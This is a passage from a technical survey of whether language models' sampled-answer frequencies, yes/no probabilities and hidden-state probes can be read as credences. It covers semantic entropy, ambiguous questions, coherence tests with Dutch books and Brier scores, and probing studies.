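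Tomov and colleagues tested whether semantic entropy tracks ignorance as their formula defines it. To estimate $p^*$, they counted how often English Wikipedia states each correct answer together with the key words of the question. For "What is one essential component of the fire triangle?" the estimates were 0.35 for heat, 0.36 for fuel and 0.29 for oxygen. They did this for 468 questions from MAQA, a dataset of questions with several answers, and 2,553 from AmbigQA, which includes ambiguous questions. They drew 30 answers per question from six models, three base and three instruction-tuned. They then took pairs of questions and measured how often the one with higher entropy was also the one where the model was more ignorant, where 0.5 is chance. Averaged over the six models, the result was 0.82 on ordinary trivia, 0.61 on AmbigQA and 0.55 on MAQA. When the correct answers were most varied,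 the result was worse than chance.

Part of this failure comes from how Tomov and colleagues define ignorance. Suppose a model always answers "oxygen" to the fire question. Every answer is correct, but the model would get an ignorance of about 2.2 nats, because they assign a share of 0.01 to each answer in $p^*$ that the model never gives. A model that guesses evenly among four birthplaces gets only 1.39 nats. A model can therefore score as more ignorant because it gives answers in different proportions from Wikipedia, even if it has no false or missing beliefs. This matters most for instruction-tuned models, whose entropy was near 0 on most questions. The proof that $p$ can't separate ignorance from variety doesn't depend on the Wikipedia counts, but the scores near chance do.

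### Ambiguous questions

A question can also have several correct answers because it has several meanings. Cole, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Selectively Answering Ambiguous Questions*, separated uncertainty about what a question means from uncertainty about the answer once the meaning is fixed. With $d$ for an interpretation of the question $q$, the probability of an answer $a$ is

$$P(a \mid q) = \sum_d P(a \mid d)\,P(d \mid q)$$

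Cole and colleagues tested PaLM, a Google language model, on questions from AmbigQA, such as where the new Fallout game takes place, which is ambiguous because the series has several games. The model wrote out an interpretation before it answered, and an answer counted as correct if it was right under any interpretation. Their confidence score was the share of ten samples that matched the model's most likely answer. Its AUROC was 0.821 on ambiguous questions and 0.830 on unambiguous ones. When the likelihood of a single answer was the confidence score instead, the AUROC was 0.731 on ambiguous questions and 0.843 on unambiguous ones.

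These good results can be consistent with the later ones. A model given an ambiguous question often picks one meaning and answers that, so its answers needn't vary in meaning. Goloburda and colleagues found this in the questions with missing information. Their models hardly ever asked for clarification, and uncertainty scores were lower on these questions than on questions the models got wrong.

Ambiguous questions create the opposite problem for the credence reading. If a model asked "Where is the World Cup going to be?" always names the host country of the men's tournament, its semantic confidence is 1. That might match its credence about where the men's tournament will be, but it doesn't show that the model is sure which tournament the person meant. Cole and colleagues also tried to predict from the sampled answers whether a question was ambiguous. Their best method was right 58% of the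 time, compared with 53% for calling every question ambiguous.

### Adding the answers together

Wang and colleagues sum the unnormalised likelihoods of a model's different sampled answers, so that variety no longer lowers the score. In their example, 20 answers to a request for an over-the-counter headache drug include six that name acetaminophen and twelve that name ibuprofen. Acetaminophen's share is only 0.3, although 90% of the answers are correct. On the mixture of questions with one, two, four and six correct answers, their sum had an AUROC of 0.767 with Llama-3.1-70B, compared with 0.753 for agreement and 0.725 for semantic entropy.

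But the sum doesn't separate knowledge from ignorance. In both the prime and birthplace examples, the likelihoods add up to 1 if each distinct answer counts once, and to an average of 5 over 20 samples if repeated answers count each time. The score is low when a model spreads its answers over many unlikely names, which probably explains its success at detecting errors. At best, it measures a credence that the right answer is among those the model tends to give. For the birthplace, that credence could be 1 while the credence in each town is 0.25. When Wang and colleagues normalised the likelihoods and added up every cluster, the total was always 1, so the AUROC was exactly 0.5.

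### Asking for the full list

Another repair is to ask for all the primes below 10. "2, 3, 5, 7" and "7, 5, 3, 2" give the same set, so a model that always lists all four has a semantic confidence of 1 and an entropy of 0. Only one set can be correct, so the probability the model gives to a set can be a credence in a proposition such as "the primes below 10 are exactly 2, 3, 5 and 7".

Lists also provide a number for each candidate. Suppose nine lists out of ten contain only 2, 3, 5 and 7, and the tenth also includes 9. The correct set has a frequency of 0.9, while 7 has a frequency of 1 and 9 has a frequency of 0.1. The candidates' frequencies sum to 4.1, the average length of a list. Because they don't have to sum to 1, they have the right form for credences in propositions that can be true together.

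*MAQA* (Yang, Yoo and Lee, 2024) introduced the dataset that Tomov and colleagues later adapted. Its 2,042 questions ask for complete lists, such as the judges in the first season of *Britain's Got Talent*. On the factual questions, agreement between five repeated lists detected errors with an average AUROC of 0.79, compared with 0.81 for agreement between answers to a separate set of single-answer questions. The AUROC for the entropy of an answer's first token dropped more, from 0.75 on single-answer questions to 0.68 on lists. For Qwen1.5-7B, however, the AUROC for agreement fell from 0.82 to 0.62. Yang and colleagues also graded lists chiefly by the proportion of listed answers that were right, so a model that always listed the same three of the four primes would get full marks.

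The probability of the next item in a list is harder to interpret. If a model knows the four primes and lists them in random order, it gives the first a probability of 1/4, the second 1/3, the third 1/2 and the last 1. Its confidence seems to rise as it writes, though its beliefs stay the same. On reasoning tasks, Yang and colleagues found higher probabilities after the first answer and interpreted them as growing overconfidence, but some of the rise could come from having fewer answers left.

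The frequencies from lists may not be credences either. A model that lists every answer it thinks more likely than not would include a candidate every time, whether its credence was 0.6 or 0.99. When a question has many correct answers, a model might also leave out one it was certain of because it stopped early. Yang and colleagues included 50 questions with an average of about 33 correct answers, such as one asking for the members of the Commonwealth.

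### Judging each answer separately

An analyst can also ask the model whether 7 is a prime below 10, then ask the same about every other candidate. Each question has its own yes and no, so the probability of "yes" can be near 1 for every correct answer. Each probability is also about the proposition of interest, that the candidate is correct. Of the repairs, this one comes closest to the definition of a credence, but it still has the problems with hedges and with the wording of yes/no questions.

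In the experiments by Wang and colleagues, P(True) was steadier than agreement, falling by only four points as the number of correct answers rose from one to six. But it averaged 79% on single-answer questions, where the model was right 48% of the time. It also ranked answers less well than agreement did, with an AUROC of 0.729 against 0.802 on single-answer questions and 0.667 against 0.753 on the full mixture. Showing the model its other sampled answers before it judged raised the AUROC on the mixture to 0.711, still below agreement. Although P(True) concerns the right proposition, it was a poorer guide than agreement to whether that proposition is true.

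One reason may be that models favour their own answers. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026) compares a model's confidence in an answer from a user with its confidence in the same answer from the model itself. For one group of wrong answers, confidence was close to 0 when the user gave them but as high as 60% when the model did. This difference doesn't reflect evidence about whether the answers were true.

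Analysts should therefore also test candidates the model would not generate on its own. If it assigns 95% to 7 being prime and also 95% to 9 being prime, the high probability for 7 may only reflect a tendency to answer yes. The probabilities for all the candidates should sum to roughly the number of correct ones. That sum should be 100% for the four mutually exclusive options in *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*, and 400% for the numbers from 1 to 9, because four of them are prime.

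### Showing the model a candidate answer

Yadkori and colleagues proposed a different test in 2024, which Tomov and colleagues describe and evaluate. The experimenter puts an answer in the prompt and measures how the probabilities of the model's answers change. A model that knows the answer should be less likely to change it after seeing a wrong one. If the prompt suggests 9 as a prime below 10, a model that knows the primes should still divide its answers among 2, 3, 5 and 7. A model that is guessing should name 9 more often.

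Mutual information measures how much one answer reveals about another. If the model's next answer doesn't depend on the one in the prompt, the mutual information is 0, however varied the answers are. If a model is guessing among four answers and copies whichever one it sees, the mutual information is $\ln 4$, or 1.39 nats. In principle, this distinguishes between having four correct primes to choose from and not knowing a birthplace. It also avoids the limit that Tomov and colleagues proved, because it uses more information than the distribution of answers to a single prompt.

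The test assumes that a model follows the prompt only out of ignorance. Tomov and colleagues consider this unrealistic, citing research on conflicts between what a model has learned and what its prompt contains. A model might repeat an answer in deference to the user, or it might avoid repeating one. If a model that has learned the primes always names a different prime from the one in its prompt, the mutual information is $\ln 4 - \ln 3$, or 0.29 nats, even though the model isn't ignorant of the answers.

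In the experiments, the method averaged 0.80 on trivia, 0.61 on AmbigQA and 0.56 on MAQA, almost the same as semantic entropy. These results are weaker evidence against the method than they seem, because it was scored by distance from the Wikipedia proportions. A model that always says "oxygen" and ignores misleading suggestions would pass the prompting test but count as ignorant on this measure. A fairer test would check whether the method predicts which answers are false.

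Even a successful version of the method would measure how easily a suggestion changes the model's answers. This reflects a belief's stability more than its strength, so the method would not directly measure a credence.

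## Coherence across related questions

The cluster shares for one question sum to 1 by construction, so they are coherent even if the model answers at random. To test whether a model's probabilities are coherent, a researcher has to ask separate questions whose answers the axioms connect:

- A claim and its negation should have probabilities that sum to 1.
- A conjunction ("A and B") should be no more probable than either of its parts.
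- If exactly one of several options is correct, their probabilities should sum to 1 when the researcher asks about each option separately.
- A yes/no question about an answer should give the same probability as that answer's share under the open question.

None of these tests requires the correct answers, so they also work on forecasts that nobody can check yet.

### A sure loss on Australia's capital

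Suppose a model is asked an open-ended question about Australia's capital and gives Canberra a cluster probability of 0.6. In a separate session, it is asked "Is Canberra the capital of Australia?" and answers yes with probability 0.9. When asked "Is Sydney the capital of Australia?", it answers yes with probability 0.4. Australia has only one capital, so the two yes probabilities should not add up to more than 1, but they add up to 1.3.

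Someone who adopted these two numbers as credences would pay 90 cents for a bet that pays a dollar if the capital is Canberra and 40 cents for the same bet on Sydney, for a total of $1.30.

| The capital is | Canberra bet pays | Sydney bet pays | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Canberra | $1 | $0 | −$0.30 |
| Sydney | $0 | $1 | −$0.30 |
| Another city | $0 | $0 | −$1.30 |

The bettor loses at least 30 cents whichever city is the capital. Philosophers call such a set of bets a Dutch book. The mathematician Bruno de Finetti proved that a set of probabilities for finitely many events is coherent if and only if nobody can make a Dutch book against it.

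The probabilities from the open question and the yes/no question about Canberra also conflict, since 0.6 and 0.9 can't both be the model's credence in the same claim. Rescaling the yes/no answers to sum to 1 gives Canberra 0.69, which is closer to 0.6 but doesn't match it. A defender of the credence reading can say that one format measures the credence and the other distorts it, perhaps because the model tends to say yes. The defender then needs a reason to trust one format other than its number looking better. Incoherence alone doesn't prove that a model lacks credences, because people's credences are often incoherent too.

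Andrews and Sarkar (2026), in *Dutch Books for Language Models*, turn the sure loss into a measure of incoherence. Let $p_i$ be the probability for event $i$, and let $M_{ij}$ be 1 if the event happens in outcome $j$ and 0 otherwise. The measure is the largest profit per dollar staked that someone betting against the model could guarantee:

$$\ell(p) = \max_{\sum_i |b_i| \le 1}\; \min_j\; \sum_i b_i\,(M_{ij} - p_i)$$

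Here $b_i$ is the stake on event $i$, and a negative stake is a bet against it. In the Canberra example, the opponent sells two one-dollar bets and is sure to gain 30 cents, so the measure is 0.15. Andrews and Sarkar show that this measure always equals the smallest adjustment that would make the probabilities coherent. In this example, lowering the yes and no probabilities by 0.15 each, to 0.75 and 0.25, makes them coherent.

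### Claims, negations and exhaustive options

In *Beyond Calibration* (September 2026), Li, He and Li tested several of these rules on 160 items, each with three possible labels of which exactly one applied. For 100 items, the question was whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither. The other 60 asked what a medical abstract implied for a research question. For each label, the researchers asked whether it applied, whether it did not apply, and whether one of the other two applied. They also asked which of the three applied.

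They compared Jev, a commercial "typed-decision" model that returns a probability for a declared question instead of text, with Qwen3.8-27B, a general language model run without its reasoning mode. They obtained Qwen's probabilities in two ways. The first-token readout is the probability that the reply begins with "yes", divided by the combined probability that it begins with "yes" or "no". The stated readout is a probability that the model writes out.

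| Result | Jev | Qwen, first token | Qwen, stated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average gap between the sum for a claim and its negation and 1 | 0.064 | 0.293 | 0.122 |
| The same gap with its sign | +0.054 | −0.264 | +0.054 |
| Pairs with "yes" to both, out of 480 | 31 | 4 | 47 |
| Pairs with "no" to both, out of 480 | 1 | 196 | 10 |
| Sum over the three labels, asked separately | 1.14 | 0.71 | 1.03 |
| Average gap between yes/no and multiple-choice probabilities | 0.091 | 0.131 | not tested |

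Jev was the most coherent on negation, but its gap was still about five times the 0.013 that random variation between identical requests would produce. Its probabilities for the three labels averaged 0.38 instead of one third, so they summed to about 1.14 instead of 1. Qwen's first-token readout gave too little total probability to a claim and its negation when the label was "entailment". It gave an average of 0.11 to the claim that the label applied and 0.42 to the claim that it did not, for a total of 0.53 instead of 1.

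The last row is closest to the Canberra example because it compares a yes/no question with one that offers all the answers at once. After rescaling the yes/no probabilities to sum to 1, the difference was still 0.096 for Jev and 0.085 for Qwen.

The two readouts of Qwen broke the negation rule in opposite directions on the same questions. The size of the incoherence therefore depends partly on how the researcher extracts a number, so a failure could come from the readout even if the model has a coherent credence. Some of the gap may also come from wording. Jev's probabilities for "not X" and "Y or Z", which describe the same event here, differed by 0.060 on average, about as much as its negation gap. Li and colleagues did not include a control that only reworded the questions.

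In *OptimismBench*, Cho and Koshiyama (2026) tested whether the probabilities that models give to an everyday outcome and its negation sum to 100. They described 60 situations, such as a student preparing for an exam, and asked separately for the probability of success and of failure, which the models wrote as whole numbers from 0 to 100. GPT-5.4 gave one student a 72% chance of passing and a 20% chance of not passing, a total of 92%. Averaged over the situations, the two numbers summed to more than 100 for 14 of the 16 models, by 4 to 17 points, and to less than 100 for two Claude models, by 5 and 8 points. The errors vanished when a scenario stated the relevant rate, such as a 25% admission rate, so they appeared only when the models had to estimate the probability themselves.

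### Conjunctions, evidence and hidden causes

Cho and Koshiyama also tested conjunctions and what they call dose-response, using stated probabilities for both. A dose-response test strengthens the evidence for a claim step by step and checks whether the probability moves the right way each time. Five models gave a conjunction a higher probability than one of its parts in 0% to 10% of cases. In English, the probability moved the wrong way in 28% to 33% of dose-response comparisons. Across ten languages, the rate for three of the models ranged from 26% to 47%.

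The conjunction rule is easy to satisfy, because a model that gave lower numbers to more detailed claims would pass even if the numbers were otherwise arbitrary. The dose-response rule is stricter, but a failure is harder to interpret, because it counts as incoherence only if the researchers are right about whether each added detail should raise or lower the probability.

The most recent test uses the law of total probability. Potash (2026), in *Latent Coherence*, gave seven current models short records from which they had to infer something unstated, such as whether a news source was careful. Suppose a model gives a 0.7 chance that the source is careful. It gives the source's claim a 0.9 chance of being true if the source is careful and 0.4 if it is not. Its overall probability for the claim should then be

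$$0.7 \times 0.9 + 0.3 \times 0.4 = 0.75$$

Potash asked for each of these numbers in a separate session and compared the model's direct answer with the one computed from the parts. The two differed by an average of 1.5 percentage points for GPT-6.1 Sol and 1.9 for Claude Opus 5.5. He then asked some questions in three wordings, to distinguish instability caused by rewording from inconsistency that persisted across all three. Claude Haiku 5.5, Gemini 3.8 Flash and DeepSeek V4-Pro had persistent inconsistencies of 0.27 to 0.35 on a log-odds scale, or about 7 to 9 percentage points for probabilities near one half.

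Within every model, larger inconsistencies were associated with larger errors (rank correlations of 0.40 to 0.62). This is partly arithmetic, because two answers that differ widely can't both be close to the truth. Inconsistency is still a useful warning sign because it can be computed without knowing the truth.

The coherence of the best models is weaker evidence than it seems that they have standing credences, meaning degrees of belief they hold before being asked. These questions supplied the evidence, and the models reasoned for hundreds or thousands of tokens before answering. When the prompt stated all the probabilities, every model was nearly exact on the simpler artificial records, though some were still inconsistent on claims made up of several linked parts. A model could pass by calculating the probabilities afresh each time, without the prior degree of belief that a question about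 Australia's capital would require.

### Coherent credences behind incoherent reports

Incoherent reports can also come from coherent credences. Zhu and Griffiths (2024), in *Incoherent Probability Judgments in Large Language Models*, asked GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and two LLaMA-2 models for the probabilities of 24 pairs of events and combined the stated numbers into sums that should be 0. One of them is

$$P(A) + P(B \text{ and not } A) - P(A \text{ or } B)$$

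The sums deviated from 0 in the same pattern as sums of people's judgments do. The average was close to 0 for sums with equal numbers of positive and negative terms, and it rose with each extra positive term.

Zhu and Griffiths explain this with a model of human judgment called the Bayesian Sampler. A thinker has a coherent probability $\theta$ for each event but sees it only through $N$ mental samples, which the thinker combines with a prior that favours neither extreme. If $\beta$ is the strength of the prior, the average report is

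$$\frac{N\theta + \beta}{N + 2\beta}$$

Suppose $N = 10$, $\beta = 1$, and the coherent probabilities for the three terms above are 0.6, 0.2 and 0.8. The reports are then 0.583, 0.25 and 0.75, and the sum is 0.083 instead of 0. All the reports have moved towards one half, and these shifts don't cancel because the sum has one more positive term than negative terms.

This only partly supports the credence reading. It shows that coherent credences could underlie incoherent numbers, but the data don't favour that explanation over one in which the model has no credences. Zhu and Griffiths point out that a system that answered 0.5 to every question would produce the same pattern. No model was fully coherent, but those with more parameters deviated less from coherence, which is some evidence against this alternative.

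A cluster probability estimated by counting should not have the distortion described in the Bayesian Sampler model, because no prior pulls the counted shares towards one half. Unbiased sampling from coherent probabilities gives sums that average 0. If counted shares also broke the identities on average, this kind of prior could not be the cause.

### Forecasts as prices

Andrews and Sarkar applied their measure to forecasts of stock returns. They showed each of 15 models the last 60 daily returns of an unnamed stock and asked for the probability that the next day's return would fall in a given range. Four ranges covered every possibility, and combining them produced 14 events. The models gave each probability in a separate session, to four decimal places.

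In one case, GPT-OSS-120B gave probabilities of 0.4000 and 0.3833 to two neighbouring ranges but 0.8167 to the combined range. At those prices, someone who bought a third of a bet on each of the two ranges and sold a third of a bet on the combined range would make just over one cent per dollar staked, whatever the market did. Over 100 stock-days, this guaranteed profit averaged 0.002 per dollar staked for GPT-OSS-120B, the most coherent of the 15 models, and 0.199 for Mistral Small 3.2, the least coherent. The models' accuracy varied much less, though the more coherent models also tended to be more accurate.

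Coherence depended on how Andrews and Sarkar asked their questions. When GPT-OSS-120B saw all 14 events in a single prompt, its incoherence fell almost to the level of rounding error. Irrelevant remarks increased incoherence, in some cases by an order of magnitude. Among the most damaging were remarks that the person felt optimistic or had a gut feeling that the probability was about 70%. The model could make its probabilities consistent when it saw the events together, but its answers in separate sessions did not come from one consistent set of probabilities.

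Andrews and Sarkar build on *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* (2025), in which Paleka and colleagues checked selected relations between a model's forecasts. Andrews and Sarkar say the paper also showed how to improve incoherent forecasts on average across the events, however those events turn out. They treat coherence as a property of responses, which may or may not correspond to what a model believes. Neither study claims to measure beliefs.

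### The untested number

None of these studies groups a model's sampled answers to open questions by meaning and tests the resulting cluster probabilities. Most of them test probabilities that a model writes down. The exception is the first-token readout in *Beyond Calibration*, which is close to a cluster probability for a yes/no question. The researchers told Qwen to reply with one word, and "yes" and "no" together usually had about 97% of the probability. At temperature 1, the model would therefore say "yes" at close to the rate the readout gives. The readout was the least coherent of the three numbers in that study, but this result covers one model on two kinds of material.

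*From Token Probabilities to Semantic Constraints* (Richardson, Anderson and colleagues, 2026) tests base models differently, using the probabilities they give to particular next words. For a small model, "airplane" had a probability of 0.0055 after "A computer is not an" and about 0.00003 after "A computer is an". The first probability is small even though the completed sentence is true, because the total probability is spread over the many other words that could follow. The researchers therefore rescale each probability by the effective number of plausible next words before they test rules about negation and mutually exclusive claims. They report that current base models do poorly, and that larger models satisfy some of the rules less often than smaller ones. These results depend on how the analysts choose to rescale, just as a cluster probability depends on how they group answers.

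Competition between strings also explains why the probabilities of whole sentences shouldn't be expected to be coherent. *Strong hallucinations from negation and how to fix them* (2024) gives the example of a language with only four sentences: $p$, "not $p$", an unrelated sentence $q$, and "$p$ or not $p$". If a model gives $p$ and $q$ a quarter each and "not $p$" zero, then "$p$ or not $p$" gets only a half, although it can't be false, and the probabilities of $p$ and "not $p$" sum to a quarter instead of one. Asking a separate yes/no question about each claim avoids this problem, because the answers to each question then share their own total probability of one. But it doesn't ensure that the answers to different questions agree.

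A direct test of cluster probabilities would need large samples. Suppose a model is perfectly coherent, with a 0.6 probability of saying yes to a claim and a 0.4 probability of saying yes to its negation. If a researcher estimates each probability from ten answers, their sum will differ from 1 by about 0.17 on average through sampling error alone, which is a larger gap than Qwen's stated probabilities showed. With a hundred answers to each question, the average difference is still about 0.06. Work on semantic entropy usually takes ten samples per question, which is too few to distinguish a moderately incoherent model from a coherent one unless the researcher subtracts the expected noise.

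### Whether a model ought to be coherent

A language model that places no bets cannot lose money, so the threat of a sure loss gives it no reason to be coherent. Hofweber and colleagues use another argument, published by the philosopher James Joyce in 1998, that appeals to accuracy instead. In this argument, a credence should be close to the truth, which is 1 for a true claim and 0 for a false one. The Brier score, here summed over claims rather than averaged, measures the distance. Joyce proved that for any incoherent set of credences, some coherent set has a lower Brier score whatever the facts turn out to be.

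The two yes/no probabilities from the Canberra example, 0.9 and 0.4, illustrate the theorem because the coherent pair 0.75 and 0.25 is closer to the truth than they are in every case.

| The capital is | Brier score of 0.9 and 0.4 | Brier score of 0.75 and 0.25 |
|---|---|---|
| Canberra | 0.170 | 0.125 |
| Sydney | 1.170 | 1.125 |
| Another city | 0.970 | 0.625 |

If the capital is Canberra, for example, the first score is $(1 - 0.9)^2 + (0 - 0.4)^2 = 0.17$. Someone with the first pair of credences can work out that the second pair is better without learning anything about Australia.

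The theorem allows some coherent sets of credences to score worse than some incoherent ones. Credences of 0.2 in Canberra and 0.8 in Sydney are coherent, but they score 1.28 when the capital is Canberra. The theorem also concerns the Brier score, which can improve while the share of correct verdicts falls. If a model gives a true claim 0.55 under one wording and 0.30 under another, averaging them to 0.425 lowers the Brier score from 0.69 to 0.66, but both numbers are then below one half, so both verdicts are wrong.

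*Understanding as No-Arbitrage* (2026) reports that adjusting a base model's probabilities to the nearest coherent ones, without any training, raised its accuracy on pairs of a claim and its negation from 53% to 61%, but lowered its accuracy on pairs of paraphrases from 50% to 47%. It also reports that apparent gains in coherence among larger models come partly from their becoming "more confidently degenerate". Extreme probabilities can be coherent and wrong, as when a model gives Sydney a probability of 1 as the capital of Australia and every other city 0.

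Joyce's argument applies only to something whose credences aim at the truth. Hofweber and colleagues think this includes models tuned for truthfulness but not base models, whose training text contradicts itself. Suppose that, in the training text, "yes" follows 90% of questions asking whether the capital is Canberra and 40% of those asking whether it is Sydney, perhaps because the second question often appears in stories about mistaken tourists. The model then minimizes log loss by giving "yes" probabilities of 0.9 and 0.4. Lowering them to 0.75 and 0.25 would make the model more coherent but worse at predicting the text. On this view, people differ because they learn from a world that contains no contradictions.

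Hofweber and colleagues call a base model arational, like a toaster, because the norm of coherence doesn't apply to it. So in their view it isn't irrational when it gives both a claim and its negation a probability above 0.5, whereas a tuned model with the same probabilities would be. But a tuned model started out as a base model, so when its answers conflict, it is hard to tell whether it has failed to be coherent or has kept the contradictions in its training text. The researchers therefore propose to train models from scratch on text whose inconsistency they control. In early results from related work, the models' probabilities tracked how inconsistent the text was.

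Hofweber and colleagues make a claim about what models ought to do, so showing that tuned models are incoherent doesn't refute it. But one would expect effective training for truthfulness to make models more coherent. The evidence from *OptimismBench* is mixed. Cho and Koshiyama compared 11 base models with their tuned versions on the average sum of the probabilities they gave to success and failure. Tuning cut the excess over 100 from 16 points to 2 for Qwen3-8B, but raised it from 2 points to 22 for Llama-3.1-8B. Errors can cancel out in these averages, many of the Llama base models' replies were unusable, and the tuning had many aims besides truth.

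The coherence norm is hard to combine with the case for calibration. Nakkiran and colleagues' theory predicts that base models' cluster probabilities will be calibrated, but Hofweber and colleagues hold that base models have no duty to be coherent. Models trained on rewards may have that duty, but Nakkiran and colleagues' theory gives no reason to expect them to be calibrated.

The two positions don't contradict each other, because a model can be calibrated on each form of a question and still be incoherent across them. Suppose a model gives a probability of 0.9 to each of 100 claims, of which 90 are true, and 0.1 to each of another 100, of which 10 are true. It can't tell the two groups apart when the claims are negated, so it gives all 200 negations a probability of 0.5. Since 100 of the negations are true, the model is perfectly calibrated on both the claims and the negations. Yet the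 probabilities of each claim and its negation sum to 1.4 in the first group and 0.6 in the second, so an opponent could make a Dutch book against the model on every pair.

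## What hidden states reveal before the model answers

A model that gives conflicting answers to related questions might have coherent beliefs that it reports badly, or no beliefs at all. Outputs alone can't show which is true, so researchers have also examined the numbers a network computes between reading a question and writing the first word of its answer.

### Training a probe to predict entropy

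As a network processes text, each layer computes a list of numbers for every token, called the hidden state. In LLaMA 2 7B the list has 4,096 entries. A linear probe is a simple classifier that multiplies each entry by a weight, adds up the results and turns the total into a probability:

$$P(\text{label} = 1 \mid h) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(w \cdot h + b)}}$$

Here $h$ is the hidden state, and training chooses the weights $w$ and the constant $b$ to fit labelled examples. The probe is separate from the model and doesn't change how it runs. If a probe succeeds on new examples, the hidden state contains information about the label in a simple form, but the model may not use that information.

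Kossen and colleagues trained probes to predict semantic entropy. For each question, they stored the hidden states from the model's most likely answer, then sampled ten more answers at temperature 1 and computed the entropy from how many answers shared each meaning. They excluded unlikely tokens when sampling (top-p 0.9, top-k 50), so the probes learned to predict the spread of a truncated distribution.

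The researchers sorted the questions into high and low entropy, using the cut-off that minimised the sum of squared differences between each question's entropy and its group's average. For example, if five questions have entropies of 0, 0, 0.33, 1.5 and 1.9, the best cut-off lies between 0.33 and 1.5, where the squared differences sum to 0.15. A cut-off between 0 and 0.33 would give 1.33. The probe estimates the chance that a question belongs to the high-entropy group. It doesn't indicate which answer the model favours, and it can be trained without knowing the correct answers.

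Kossen and colleagues trained probes on every layer at the last token of the question, before the model had written anything, and at the last token of the answer. They used questions from TriviaQA, SQuAD, BioASQ and NQ-Open. They tested LLaMA 2 7B and 70B, Mistral 7B and Phi-3 Mini on short answers, and LLaMA 2 70B and Llama 3 70B on full-sentence answers.

For short answers, probes at the end of the answer separated high from low entropy with AUROCs between 0.7 and 0.95, generally higher in later layers. Probes at the end of the question did only slightly worse. For full-sentence answers, the best layers were more often in the middle of the network. Kossen and colleagues suggest that the last layers mostly compute the next word, which in a full sentence often has little to do with the answer's content.

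Some of the highest scores can be explained more simply by question format. BioASQ contains many yes/no questions, whose answers have few possible meanings and so tend to have low entropy. A probe that only detected yes/no questions would do well on BioASQ, where the AUROC for LLaMA 2 7B was very high even in early layers.

### Entropy probes and accuracy probes

Kossen and colleagues also used the entropy probes to detect wrong answers, and compared them with accuracy probes, which they trained on whether answers were right. When the training and test questions came from the same dataset, the two kinds did about equally well: across six combinations of model and answer length, the entropy probes' average AUROC was between 2.0 points lower and 2.8 points higher than the accuracy probes'. On datasets that the probes had not trained on, the entropy probes did better by 2.2 to 10.5 points. Sampling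 ten answers and computing the entropy from them worked better than either kind of probe.

Kossen and colleagues offer two explanations for why the entropy probes transferred better, neither of which requires the hidden state to be a belief. One is that entropy is a property of the model, while correctness also depends on the world and on imperfect grading. In line with this, probes predicted entropy more accurately than they predicted correctness. The other is that accuracy probes learn features specific to one dataset, such as a subject in which the model is weak. That is a risk because, for the summary results, the researchers joined the hidden states of five layers, so each LLaMA 2 7B probe had 20,480 weights and only 2,000 training examples.

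Later work has mostly reused the method. *SEReDeEP* (2025) applies it to models that answer from retrieved documents and reports a loss of precision of about 10% compared with sampling. *Confidence Laundering in Agent Systems* (2026) trains probes on early, middle and late layers of a model that has just read web search results, using labels derived from the entropy of the model's sampled answers.

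### A state of the model or a feature of the question

The prompt, the network's weights and the sampling settings determine a model's cluster probabilities before it samples any answer. This is true of every language model, so it isn't evidence of belief. The probes show that a weighted sum of one hidden state can recover part of this information before the model generates its first word. This suggests a standing state that affects all of the answers, but the state might only indicate that a question is hard or unfamiliar.

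To test whether their probes responded to more than the question, Kossen and colleagues gave LLaMA 2 7B the TriviaQA passages that contain the answers. The model's accuracy rose from 26% to 78% and its average entropy fell from 1.84 to 0.50 nats. The probe's estimated chance of high entropy, which had been mostly around 0.9, also fell, although the probe had never trained on prompts with passages. A credence should respond to evidence like this. However, the experiment had no control with irrelevant passages, so the probe may have reacted to the presence of a passage rather than its content. The 26% is puzzling, because the same model answered 65% of TriviaQA questions correctly in the main experiments.

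In *No Answer Needed*, Cencerrado, Hawthorne and colleagues (2025) found a similar signal for correctness by training question-only probes on general trivia, using models with 7 to 70 billion parameters. The probes also predicted success on other knowledge datasets, and did better than the models' stated confidence. In models that sometimes answered "I don't know", that reply correlated strongly with the probe's score. Transfer between datasets makes it less likely that the probes relied on quirks of one dataset, but they could still be detecting obscure subjects, which are hard in every dataset.

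Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues (2026), in *Masked by Consensus*, tested this by training probes to predict one model's errors from another model's hidden states. If Gemma's states predict Llama's errors as well as Llama's own states do, the information is probably about the question. On full test sets, the other model's states usually did about as well. But the models were both right or both wrong on about 80% of factual questions and 75% of mathematics questions, so a signal about one model's success would also predict the other's. The researchers therefore also tested the probes only on questions that one model got right and the other got wrong. The table shows how much higher the AUROC, averaged over layers, was for a probe on the model's own states than for the best probe on another model's states.

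| Model | TriviaQA, all questions | TriviaQA, models disagree | MATH, models disagree |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B | +0.018 | +0.034 | −0.010 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.000 | +0.018 | −0.011 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | −0.010 | +0.015 | −0.004 |
| Qwen-3-32B | −0.010 | +0.022 | −0.009 |

Ashuach and colleagues conclude that models have some private information about their factual knowledge but none about their mathematics. The factual advantage is small. Gemma's advantage of 0.034 closes 6.8% of the gap to a perfect score, which implies an AUROC of about 0.50 for the other model's states and 0.53 for Gemma's own. The same calculation gives AUROCs between about 0.49 and 0.57 for the four models' own-state probes on these TriviaQA questions, which is close to chance. Selecting these questions also puts the other model's probe at a disadvantage, because any information its states contain about its own success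 is misleading when only one of the two models succeeds. The result is better evidence that private information exists than of how much there is.

Much of the signal came from familiar names and topics. Ashuach and colleagues replaced each question with a list of its names and nouns, introduced by "This text discusses", and trained new probes on the model's hidden states for that text. On the three factual datasets, these probes kept between 54% and 75% of the original probes' advantage over chance. On GSM1K, a set of school mathematics problems, they scored at chance.

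The result for mathematics seems to conflict with the finding by Pishehvar and colleagues that the entropy of a small model's answers predicted its errors on GSM8K much better than the number of steps in the solution did. The two may be compatible, because a model writes out its working in mathematics, and whether it makes a mistake may depend on steps it hasn't yet taken. Those steps would affect the sampled answers but might barely be reflected in the hidden state at the end of the question. Consistent with this, *LLMs Encode Their Failures* (2026) reports that probes can estimate a model's chance of success before it writes anything, but that this becomes harder as the model reasons for longer. The probes' measure of difficulty also differed from human judgments and predicted the models' performance better than those judgments did.

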